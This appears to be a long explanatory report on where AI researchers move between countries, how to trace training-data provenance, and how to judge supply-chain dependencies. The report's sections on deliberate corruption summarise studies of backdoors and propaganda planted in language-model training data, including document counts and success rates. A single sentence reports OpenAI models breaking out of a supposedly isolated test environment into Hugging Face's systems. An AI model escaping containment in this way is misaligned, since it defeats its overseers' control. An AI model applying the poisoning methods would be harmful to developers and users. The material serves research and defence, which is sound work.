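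The Economist found that, of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned to China by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025. The rise is evidence of change, but both percentages may be too high. Graduates who join secretive American companies and stop publishing drop out of the sample, while those who take posts at Chinese universities keep submitting to NeurIPS.

Snapshots also produce numbers that readers can mistake for a year's movement. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. Each figure is the number of people in the sample who work in the country minus the number who took a first degree there, a difference that built up over decades of migration. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the American share of workplaces as 34.2 percent,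 or about 3,516 of the 10,280 people in the sample. Subtracting the 13 percent with an American first degree, roughly 1,370 people, leaves about 2,145. China's loss is likewise the 4,174 people working there minus some 5,900 who took a first degree there.

A yearly flow counts the people who moved in each year and shows whether movement is speeding up or slowing down. The Stanford study found 31 returnees to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Interpreting a flow also requires knowing the size of the group that could move. The number of Chinese scientists working abroad also grew in those years, so each scientist's likelihood of returning could have risen less than the raw totals suggest.

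The recent net flow of researchers to the United States looks much weaker than the Carnegie total. Zeki Data, a commercial firm, compiled career records on about 800,000 people in 115 countries, excluding China. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) reports that the firm's twelve-month average of top researchers arriving in the United States minus those leaving had fallen since late 2022 to about zero. Both findings can be right, because a country that gained 2,145 people over thirty years will still have a high total for some time after the gains stop. But excluding China seriously weakens the data as evidence about American recruitment, because China supplies more of America's foreign AI researchers than any other country.

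The last method is to choose a group of researchers and find the same people later. It is slow, but only this method directly shows how many people leave. Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 675 researchers in the 2019 tracker. Exactly 100 of them had a Chinese first degree and were then working or studying at American institutions. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

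### What 87 out of 100 means

If the same fraction *d* of the group left every year for six years, then

$$(1-d)^6 = 0.87, \qquad d = 1-0.87^{1/6} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 percent a year. One hundred people is a small sample. Treating them as a random draw from all such researchers gives a 95 percent interval for the six-year stay rate of roughly 79 to 92 percent, which corresponds to between 1.3 and 3.9 percent leaving each year. The study rules out a mass departure of this group. It can't distinguish a trickle from a leak three times as large.

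The annual rate is an average and probably not a good guide to any one year. The study recorded where people were in 2019 and in 2025, so it can't show whether departures bunched together towards the end. It also includes too many long stayers, because it sampled people who were in America on a particular date. That sample could include someone who had arrived in 1995 and settled, but not someone who had finished a doctorate in 2016 and gone straight home. To find out how many of each year's new arrivals eventually leave, an analyst would have to follow everyone who began an American doctorate in, say, 2019.

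Recent graduates may be leaving faster. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70 percent of the AI researchers they knew stayed and 30 percent went back to China. An estimate based on one student's acquaintances is weak evidence, but it concerns recent graduates, the group that the 2019 sample covers worst.

A head count also gives everyone equal weight, but a group that loses ten percent of its members could lose far more than ten percent of its influence, or less. The ten who went to China included Yang, another founder, two senior figures at large technology companies and five professors at leading universities.

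### Why DeepSeek's researchers look so different

Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile people on DeepSeek's papers ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China. This finding can seem to contradict the other study's 87 percent.

Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in America and counted how many left, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, most of whom would be expected to be in China. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States, 900 stay and 100 return. DeepSeek hires 40 of those who returned, and ten of those who stayed also contribute to its papers. Then 80 percent of the DeepSeek authors who went to the United States are now in China, although only 10 percent of all the emigrants returned.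 The 70.3 percent figure would measure the general rate of return only if people who stayed in America had been as likely to appear on DeepSeek's papers as people who went home.

The Hoover study can show where DeepSeek's skills came from. Eighty of the authors had at some time had an American affiliation, so American institutions contributed to the company's knowledge even though more than half of all authors with known careers had never left the Chinese system. The 80 averaged 4,108 citations each. This figure is not directly comparable with the whole group's median of 681, because a few heavily cited people can raise an average a lot without moving a median. The group's median had risen from 249 in a year, which Johnston and Zegart attribute partly to the attention DeepSeek's papers received in 2025.

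American retention is similarly confusing because studies measure it for different groups. The Carnegie Endowment reports that 89 percent of authors with an American first degree work in the United States. NSDPI reports that retention has declined steadily since 2009, meaning that fewer researchers stay in the country after training there. Yang's return to Beijing lowers retention by NSDPI's definition, because he trained at Carnegie Mellon. It doesn't affect the 89 percent figure, which excludes everyone who came to the United States after a first degree elsewhere. That figure could falsely reassure a policymaker worried about losing foreign doctoral graduates.

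### Retention can hold while the total falls

Even a country that keeps almost everyone needs new arrivals to replace the few who go. Start with *N*₀ researchers, let a fraction *d* leave each year and let *A* new ones arrive. After *t* years the total is

$$N_t = N_0(1-d)^t + A\,\frac{1-(1-d)^t}{d}$$

Take 1,000 Chinese researchers in the United States and the 2.3 percent rate of departure. The number present after ten years depends heavily on arrivals:

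| New arrivals each year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,695 |
| 50 | 1,244 |
| 23 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 792 |

In every row, a study that followed the original 1,000 for six years would find 87 percent of them still there. Halving arrivals from 100 to 50 a year lowers the total more than raising the departure rate to 3.9 percent, the top of the interval. With 100 arrivals a year and that higher departure rate, the total would still reach about 1,510. The model leaves out retirement and optimistically assumes that newcomers are as likely to stay as everyone else.

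By one measure, America's attraction for Chinese AI researchers fell by more than half between 2019 and 2025. In 2019, 56 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were at American institutions. The 2025 share was about 22 percent, calculated from three figures in The Economist: 32 percent of authors worked in the United States, about 35 percent of those had a first degree from China, and 51 percent of all authors had one. The share is the product of the first two figures divided by the third.

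The United States has come to depend more on Chinese-educated researchers. Their share of authors at American institutions rose from 27 percent in 2019 to about 35 percent in 2025, and the Carnegie team likewise found a rise of four points since 2022. The share has grown even though a smaller fraction of the field's Chinese-educated researchers now work in America, because China now produces so many of them.

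For the same reason, a falling fraction doesn't prove that fewer people are coming. If 560 out of 1,000 researchers leave China in one period and 560 out of 3,000 in a later one, the fraction falls from 56 to 19 percent with no change in arrivals. Chinese universities have improved greatly, and many of their students now publish at NeurIPS without moving abroad. To tell whether arrivals have fallen, an analyst would need yearly numbers of new Chinese doctoral students and recruits in AI, which conference samples don't contain.

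They are also out of date. A researcher with a paper at NeurIPS 2025 may have chosen a doctoral programme in 2019 or 2020, so recent American visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not yet show in the data, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) cautions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that, as a problem for the United States, the shrinking supply of students "may ultimately be larger than the departures". The formula supports that reasoning, but it is uncertain whether the supply of AI researchers in particular is shrinking.

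None of these counts shows why people stay or go. Ma told The News International that pay in China's AI industry is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. In the same month, Lee said American packages were often double or triple the Chinese ones. They may have had different jobs in mind. Interviews or personnel records could test explanations such as pay better than more NeurIPS data.

### What "30 to one" counts

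In October 2026 The New York Times reported that there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every person who had made "the opposite journey". The Straits Times reprinted the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS wrote that one researcher "made the reverse move from the United States to China" for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. A reader could take this to mean that 30 people moved to the United States in 2025 for each one who moved to China.

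The number is a snapshot from the Carnegie Endowment. For every 30 people in the sample who took a first degree in China and work in the United States, one took a first degree in the United States and works in China. Yang and other returnees don't count towards the one because they took their first degrees in China, but someone from Shanghai who went to Michigan as an undergraduate and then moved home does. So the ratio doesn't show how many Chinese researchers are returning, and the few people it counts in China need not be foreigners.

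It also reflects the makeup of the sample, which has more than four people with a Chinese first degree for each one with an American first degree. Allowing for that, a Chinese-educated researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated one is to work in China.

In 2022 the raw ratio was 46 to one, which the same correction reduces to about 18 to one. The corrected ratios suggest that the imbalance has shrunk faster than the headline figures indicate, but the smaller group in each ratio has very few people. No more than about 1,830 Chinese-educated researchers in the 2025 sample worked outside China, so at most about 60 American-educated ones worked in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller. If it was about the size of the 2019 sample, the smaller group had at most three people, and a single career move would have changed the ratio drastically.

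The totals are more reliable evidence that China has difficulty attracting outsiders. Of the 4,174 people in the Carnegie sample who work in China, all but about 100 earned their first degree there. Of the 3,516 who work in the United States, about 2,300, or 65 percent, earned theirs in another country. The Economist found the same proportion in its own sample.

### India, Europe, Canada and the Gulf

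India has long sent researchers abroad. In the 2019 tracker, 11 percent of those at American institutions had an Indian first degree, as many as had a European one. The Carnegie team found that India's share of top researchers fell by two points between 2022 and 2025, and that a smaller share of Indian researchers worked in the United States. Zeki Data expects India to stop losing talent and start gaining it. There is little sign of a gain at NeurIPS yet. India accounts for about half a percent of the workplaces on The Economist's map, and no Indian institution is on Carnegie's list of the top 30. (The counts on the map add up to more than the number of authors in the sample, perhaps because some people appear twice, so its shares are safer to use than its totals.)

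Europe educates more leading researchers than it employs. In 2019 it educated 17 percent of the authors in the tracker and employed 10 percent. By 2025 it kept 60 percent of the researchers it educated, a lower rate than China's for the first time, although it had become a slightly more attractive place to work since 2022. Britain has about 4 percent of the workplaces on the map, Germany a little less and France just under 2 percent. China already had more of these researchers than the whole of Europe in 2019, although City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* presents figures from the same analysis as news of China passing Britain.

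In NSDPI's results, Canada, like Australia, Britain, France and Germany, trains a very small and declining share of top researchers and loses more than it gains. On The Economist's map it has 2.4 percent of the workplaces, slightly less than Singapore. The net loss doesn't show whether the people who leave are Canadian graduates or foreigners who came for a doctorate and moved on. A Canadian official would want to know, since the first group might respond to better jobs and the second to an easier route to residence.

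NSDPI found only two American partners without a net loss of AI researchers, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. South Korea educates many researchers and keeps 77 percent of them, by Carnegie's count. Saudi Arabia has few to lose, so a modest number of foreign recruits gives it a net gain. It has about 0.2 percent of the workplaces on The Economist's map, and the United Arab Emirates has about 0.5 percent. Zeki Data expects the Gulf states to gain more researchers. If they do, most of their researchers will have trained elsewhere and could leave again. That would make the Gulf's position closer to America's than to China's, but the Gulf lacks the universities that let the United States train some of its own replacements.

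## How to trace where AI data comes from

Researchers can be traced through their degrees and employers, but most of the people who supply data to an AI developer are anonymous. They include anyone who has written a web page. To trace a dataset, an analyst works backwards through its provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who handled it and on what terms. For most web text, that record ends before the analyst can identify even the country of origin.

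### Kinds of data and their suppliers

Developers use at least seven kinds of data, and the search for the supplier starts in a different place for each.

| Kind of data | Where to look for the supplier | Usual host | Whose work it is | Law to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | The dataset's documentation, then each document's web address | Common Crawl, Hugging Face | Writers and website owners | Copyright and privacy law |
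| Licensed collections | Contracts and publishers' announcements | The developer | Authors, photographers, musicians | The contract, then copyright |
| Human labelling | The contractor and its subcontractors | The labelling firm | Annotators, often abroad | Labour law where they live |
| Expert-written tasks | Recruitment adverts and contracts | The labelling firm or the developer | Doctors, lawyers, programmers | Contract terms on ownership and secrecy |
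| User conversations | The product's privacy policy | The developer | Customers | Privacy law where they live |
| Test sets | The paper that introduced them | GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle | Researchers and annotators | Licences of the set and of its sources |
| Genomes, satellite images and other specialist data | The hospital, archive or satellite operator | An archive that controls access | Patients, scientists, engineers | Health-privacy law, licences and limits on export |

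The organization that hosts a dataset is often not the one that supplied it. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council, gives the example of a university website that offers datasets for testing image recognition. The university may have made the datasets, or it may store whatever outsiders upload.

Which law applies can depend on where a developer copied the data. Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI over an image generator, but its main claim about training largely fell away because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In November 2025 the High Court in London also held that the model's weights were not "infringing copies" of the photographs. In June of that year, a US court had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports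 that courts have so far tended to accept training itself but not the use of unlawfully acquired copies. A developer therefore needs to know how it acquired each book as well as how it used it.

AI models are a growing source of text for training data. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, audited 3,916 public datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In 2020 the datasets contained less than a thousandth as much model-written text as text from online encyclopedias, and by 2024 they contained a tenth as much. OpenAI made most of the models that wrote this text, and its terms forbid using their output to build competing products, which also affects distillation.

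### Following a web page into a Swiss model

FineWeb2 is one of the best-documented training datasets. Hugging Face built it from 96 snapshots by Common Crawl, an American non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. According to the paper *FineWeb2* (2025), the dataset contains 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 pairings of a language and a script. The developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, are among its users.

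Suppose an Egyptian cook posts a recipe in Arabic, at a .com address, on a server in France. The recipe could cross three borders before a Swiss team trains a model on it, and a fourth when the team posts the model on Hugging Face.

| Step | Place | What an outsider can check | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cook posts the recipe | Egypt | The text | Who wrote it, and whether they copied it |
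| A company serves the page | France | The server's location | Who controls the site |
| Common Crawl copies it | United States | Web address, date and raw page | Whether the author agreed |
| Hugging Face filters it into FineWeb2 | United States | Address, language and filtering method | Which country the text came from |
| The Apertus team trains on it | Switzerland | The datasets and the code | How much the recipe changed the model |

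A missing country of origin matters most to anyone measuring dependence. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. Using clues in the web address, such as a national domain ending or a language setting, they assigned a region to 25.6 percent of the documents, but had high confidence in the answer for only 7.7 percent.

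Even those answers are uncertain. The researchers compared the regions assigned to 1,000 of the high-confidence addresses with the server's location and the locale declared in the page's code. The region matched the server in 21.9 percent of cases and the declared locale in 41.4 percent. All three agreed in 9.1 percent. A server's location shows where a company rents computers, which for the recipe would be France. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore treat their labels as weak evidence about a page and no evidence about its author's nationality. Any claim that a given share of a model's training text "comes from" one country deserves the same caution.

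FineWeb2 also supplies training data for *EngGPT2*, an Italian model whose developers call it "sovereign". According to *EngGPT2* (2026), they used the German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish parts, so the Arabic recipe would not be in it. FineWeb2's licence allows commercial use, subject to Common Crawl's own terms. Hugging Face masked e-mail addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain, and people can fill in a form to have theirs removed. The Italian developers control their model and hold a copy of the data, but they would need another crawl, by Common Crawl or by themselves, to get newer web text.

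### Checking the suppliers

Sherman divides the data supply chain into seven parts: training data, testing data, models, model architectures (the models' designs), model weights, application programming interfaces (through which other programs send requests to a model) and software development kits (which help programmers build a model into an app). He wants policymakers to consider all seven because, he argues, Washington focused first on the quantity of training data and then on model weights, and neglected the rest each time.

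The "know your supplier" method draws on the checks banks make on customers. A developer finds out who owns each supplier, where it is incorporated, and whether a criminal group or a foreign state could influence it. The developer also examines the supplier's security through contract terms, training and independent audits. It can also ask for an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components of a system.

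The method suits a labelling contractor, because the developer can refuse to sign the contract. It can give false reassurance about web text. Common Crawl would easily pass an ownership check, yet it copies pages that millions of strangers can edit. Sherman partly recognises this difficulty, noting that encryption and access controls protect data after a developer has collected it but do nothing about text that was bad from the start. He also concedes that free datasets often have unclear chains of custody.

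Outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose, which is often too little for either check. Moonshot did not disclose the training data of Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's model. Music systems have the same problem. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists them in tables, where 43 of the 105 rows describe the data only with a code meaning that it was undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. European rules now require developers to describe their training data, but *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) warns that companies may comply with descriptions too vague to trace. It adds that scraped text often keeps its web address and date, whereas audio copied from CDs or broadcasts may have nothing that links it to an owner.

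Published documentation can be wrong, too. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that auditors had to piece together the size and origin of several datasets from scattered tables. In two cases, a paper's summary contradicted its own methods section about where the data came from.

Licences are particularly unreliable. Longpre and colleagues traced each dataset back through code repositories, websites and papers to its original sources. Only 25 percent of the text datasets had a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8 percent of the text, by volume, had at least one source with such a restriction. People had repeatedly repackaged the datasets without passing on the terms. It is unclear whether a court would enforce all those terms, but a company that read only the final dataset's licence would have missed the restrictions on 79 percent of the text.

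Good records make it possible to select data by origin and licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, used the Data Provenance Initiative's records to choose task datasets with open licences, recognised public-domain sources and no model-written text.

### Reliance on a few sources

Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large American open dataset, and all of those in the web datasets FineWeb and DCLM. Chinese developers also use it. Some of the 11 open Chinese datasets examined in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled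 BPE Token Statistics* (2026) derive from Common Crawl, including the Chinese part of OSCAR.

If Common Crawl closed, the existing copies would survive, and the largest companies could run crawlers of their own. Universities and small developers would have the most trouble getting new text. A less visible weakness is that everyone who uses Common Crawl inherits the same gaps. The crawler skips pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

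Alternatives to web crawls contain different material. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a multilingual, openly licensed collection that shares less than 2 percent of its pages with FineWeb's 1,000 largest sites. The collection is therefore a valuable addition to a web crawl, but it would be a poor replacement.

Speech and video data depend on a single company, Google, which owns YouTube. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, YouTube supplied 69 percent of the speech and 71 percent of the video. Its terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site but give Google a licence to use the videos, which may extend to training models. Google is therefore much closer to controlling a chokepoint than Common Crawl, which has no comparable power over its users.

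The number of languages in a dataset can be misleading. The web dataset mC4 covers 101 languages, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. For many of the smaller languages in FineWeb2, almost all the text comes from the Bible or Wikipedia. Al Ghussin and colleagues divided part of the data into nearly 6,000 combinations of language and region, and in 34 percent of them one website supplied more than half of the documents. The owner of such a site could remove or rewrite most of what a model learns about the people who speak that language in that region.

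The organisations that make datasets are concentrated too. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, North American and European organisations accounted for 93 percent of the text and about 60 percent of the speech and video, while African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2 percent of each. The text was mostly for the later stages of training. The number of countries represented has risen every year, but the inequality between them has not changed significantly since 2013.

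Those figures do not show who labelled the data. The auditors assigned each dataset to the country where the organisation that released it has its headquarters, so a dataset that Kenyans labelled for a San Francisco company counts as American. Sherman leaves labour out of his seven parts to keep the scope manageable, and refers readers to a 2023 *TIME* investigation, which found that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers on less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Labelling firms also recruit in India and the Philippines. Datasets seldom name the workers, so an analyst has to find them through contractors, job adverts, court records and interviews. A developer that knows only its main contractor may not notice that two supposedly separate suppliers use the same workforce.

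### Withdrawn permission and lost hosts

A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. The owner can also block their network addresses or change the site's terms. Reddit and Stack Overflow, large discussion sites, have adopted restrictive terms. In an earlier study, *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and others called the trend "the rapid decline of the AI data commons".

These restrictions mainly affect new text and new developers. A company that copied a forum in 2020 still has the copy, while a start-up that asks today may have to pay or do without the text. The Apertus team applied the restrictions retroactively by removing older text from sites that now block crawlers, but few competitors have a commercial reason to do the same. Blocking may also change the mix of views in the data, which *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025)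 investigates. If newspapers of one political leaning block crawlers more often than others, the remaining text will lean the other way, even though nobody has tampered with it.

Whole datasets can also disappear. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English collection from the research group EleutherAI, included Books3, a set of books from a pirate library. The Pile later went offline, and the Common Pile took its place. Copies survived, and researchers were still using text from the Pile in experiments published in 2025. But someone who downloads an unofficial copy has no authoritative version to compare it with, so they cannot easily tell whether anyone has altered it. Keeping a dated copy, with a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does, is an easy way to solve that problem. Datasets that consist only of web addresses are more fragile, since the pages can disappear or get new owners.

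### Breaches at data suppliers

A labelling firm may hold its customers' instructions to annotators, examples of good and bad answers, and the workers' personal details. Anyone who stole the instructions would learn what a developer was trying to teach its next model. If the firm served several developers, one breach could expose them all. Sherman's security checks address the risk that a supplier's weak passwords will undo its customer's precautions.

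An intruder who only altered labels could be harder to detect than one who stole data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often get data for fine-tuning from outside contractors whom an adversary could infiltrate. Fine-tuning is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. In their fine-tuning tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, and increasing the good examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. It is much less certain how easily anyone could get such examples past a real contractor's checks.

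### Deliberate corruption

The same team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran a larger experiment on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from web text. It tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupt documents into the training text. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. In this study the behaviour was harmless, as the model produced gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every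 combination three times, which made 72 models.

One hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. The number of documents an attacker needed therefore did not grow with model size, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

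Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easier than teaching it most behaviours an attacker would want. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic added that an attacker's main difficulty was getting documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them.

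Graf and colleagues measured that difficulty by simulating planted comments on real web pages from Common Crawl. They multiplied the share of pages with comments, the share of planted comments that survived conversion to plain text, and the share of those that passed a developer's filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker would need nearly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation. They also note that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that total.

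Later studies disagree about whether larger models are safer from poisoned training data. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. After instruction training on clean data, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect and one of 709 million kept less than 15 percent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for a backdoor whose trigger made a model run a harmful command on the user's computer. After later training on clean data, and with 32 tries at each task, the attack succeeded on 13.1 percent of tasks at 600 million parameters and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. With a different kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 10.5 percent.

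The difference may lie in what each team planted. Ordinary training can weaken a general preference for one company but may never affect a response to one rare cue. Hu and colleagues' main result also required far more corrupt text, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. At roughly 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on their largest model, which suggests that an attack on the scale of the 2025 experiment can sometimes survive later training. All of these models were much smaller than Kimi K2, so the risk to the largest systems remains uncertain.

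Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues corrupted averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. A company that downloads a foreign model and checks only its abilities could miss this kind of flaw.

A government can spread propaganda through training data without a hidden trigger, by publishing thousands of plausible articles and waiting for crawlers to collect them. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, removed nonsense and odd instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Filters that look for bad writing will probably miss competent propaganda for the same reason. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments used small models and preferences between companies such as Boeing and Airbus. An analyst can look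 for a campaign by checking whether many sites in a dataset repeat the same claims and share an owner.

Corrupt data can also simply make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with a share ε of corrupt text and measured Δ, the relative rise in their error on clean text. They found roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

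where *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. Standard smooth models of learning predict that *a* is 2, so halving the corruption would cut the damage to a quarter. In the theory that Halder and colleagues propose instead, *a* is below 2, and removing half of the bad text helps less than that.

Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers that a source is corrupt. If every document still has its web address and date, a developer can find the suspect pages, remove them and identify which models trained on them. This is harder with merged datasets. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* recommends that their makers publish a table showing which earlier dataset supplied each part. Without one, a developer may learn that a source is corrupt but be unable to tell whether its model trained on it.

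## How to test which dependencies are vulnerable

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that companies in allied countries stopped work mid-task and that most had no remedy under their contracts. Anthropic restored international access to Fable, the more widely used model, on 1 July.

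Anyone tracing suppliers on 11 June could have seen that those companies depended on Anthropic. To judge whether this made them vulnerable, an analyst would also have needed to know how concentrated the supply was, who could cut it off, how long a replacement would take, and whether the supplier depended on its users in return.

### How concentrated is the supply?

The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares:

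$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

If four suppliers have shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent, the sum of their squared shares is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36. The sum is 1 for a single supplier and 1/*n* for *n* equal suppliers. Since 1/0.36 is about 2.8, the four-supplier market is roughly as concentrated as one with three equal suppliers. Economists often square percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.36 into 3,600. On that scale, US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, as Akimitsu notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

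The index depends on whether the analyst counts suppliers by company or by government. If the two largest suppliers are companies in the same country, one government could stop both. Counting by government gives shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent and an index of 0.66. Because of the June order, counting by government is more useful for a European company that buys American models.

The result also depends on which suppliers the analyst leaves out. Hung calculated an index of 2,578 for AI publications in 2025, up from 1,948 in 2020, mainly because China's share grew. The calculation covers eight countries and the European Union, which together produced about 82 percent of the world's AI papers, and Hung scaled their shares up to 100 percent before squaring them. Without that scaling, the index is about 1,714. Adding the missing countries could lift it past 1,800 only if at least one of them produced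 more than 4 percent of the world's papers. Whether AI research counts as highly concentrated may therefore depend on whether the shares are scaled up.

Even a perfect index would not measure how long it takes to replace a supplier. Suppose that four firms label images and four countries train senior researchers, with shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent in each group. The index is 0.36 in both cases. If the largest labelling firm closed, its rivals might hire enough annotators within weeks. If the largest country stopped its researchers from leaving, universities elsewhere would need years to train others. The formula uses only current shares. It leaves out how fast the remaining suppliers could grow and how long users could manage with what they already have.

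Regulators use the index mainly to look for companies that could raise prices, but Akimitsu points out that the threat from a chokepoint is losing the input altogether. A high index doesn't always mean that the input can be lost. If one laboratory has written every paper on a method, the index is 1, but the laboratory can't take the papers back from people who have downloaded them.

### Who could cut it?

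Anthropic did not choose to withdraw its models, so a list of who could cut off a supply has to include others besides the supplier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, before June 2026 companies planned only for losing a supplier through some failure that the supplier could fix. China could also restrict the next generation of its companies' models, which would hurt countries that rely on them as a backup in case Washington restricts American ones.

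When supply is indirect, more parties can cut it off. Cen and colleagues found a report that the Chinese company ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI, Microsoft or the US government could presumably end that arrangement. A change of ownership can also create a risk. Scale AI prepared training data for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of the company, which left Google with a data supplier almost half owned by a rival.

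Accidents also belong on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of the model host Hugging Face, though nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI was testing the models in what it believed was an isolated environment.

### How long would replacement take?

Replacement time matters only relative to how long the user can carry on without new supplies. If finding a substitute takes *R* days and existing stocks last *B* days, the user goes without for *R* − *B* days, or not at all if *B* is larger. Cursor holds a copy of Kimi K2.5, so for that model *B* is as long as the model stays useful. For a company that pays for access to a closed model, *B* is zero. A company that had already tested a second model might have switched within hours on 12 June, while one that waited for Fable would have gone without it for 19 days.

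A substitute may also be worse. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, is an obvious fallback for somebody who loses access to American models. British and American government testers gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A security team would notice that difference, but a team summarising documents might not. Any estimate of replacement time therefore has to specify the task.

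A state with enough money can replace almost anything it depends on. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a similar reaction to the June order, and Reiners (2026) observes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the shutoff increased Europe's interest in developing its own AI. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace. They recommend cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access and the ability to run open-weight models on domestic computers.

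### Does the supplier depend on you?

A supplier that would be hurt by a break with its customers has a reason to avoid one. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI under agreements that expire in 2027. The two companies need fresh text, while Reddit earns money from them and gets many of its readers through Google's search engine. Reddit's chief executive calls the dependence mutual, but it may be weakening. Google's AI summaries now answer questions that used to send people to Reddit, and Reddit has begun to reconsider the value of such deals.

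Mutual dependence restrains only whoever bears the loss. Anthropic lost business because of the June order, but the Commerce Department made the decision.

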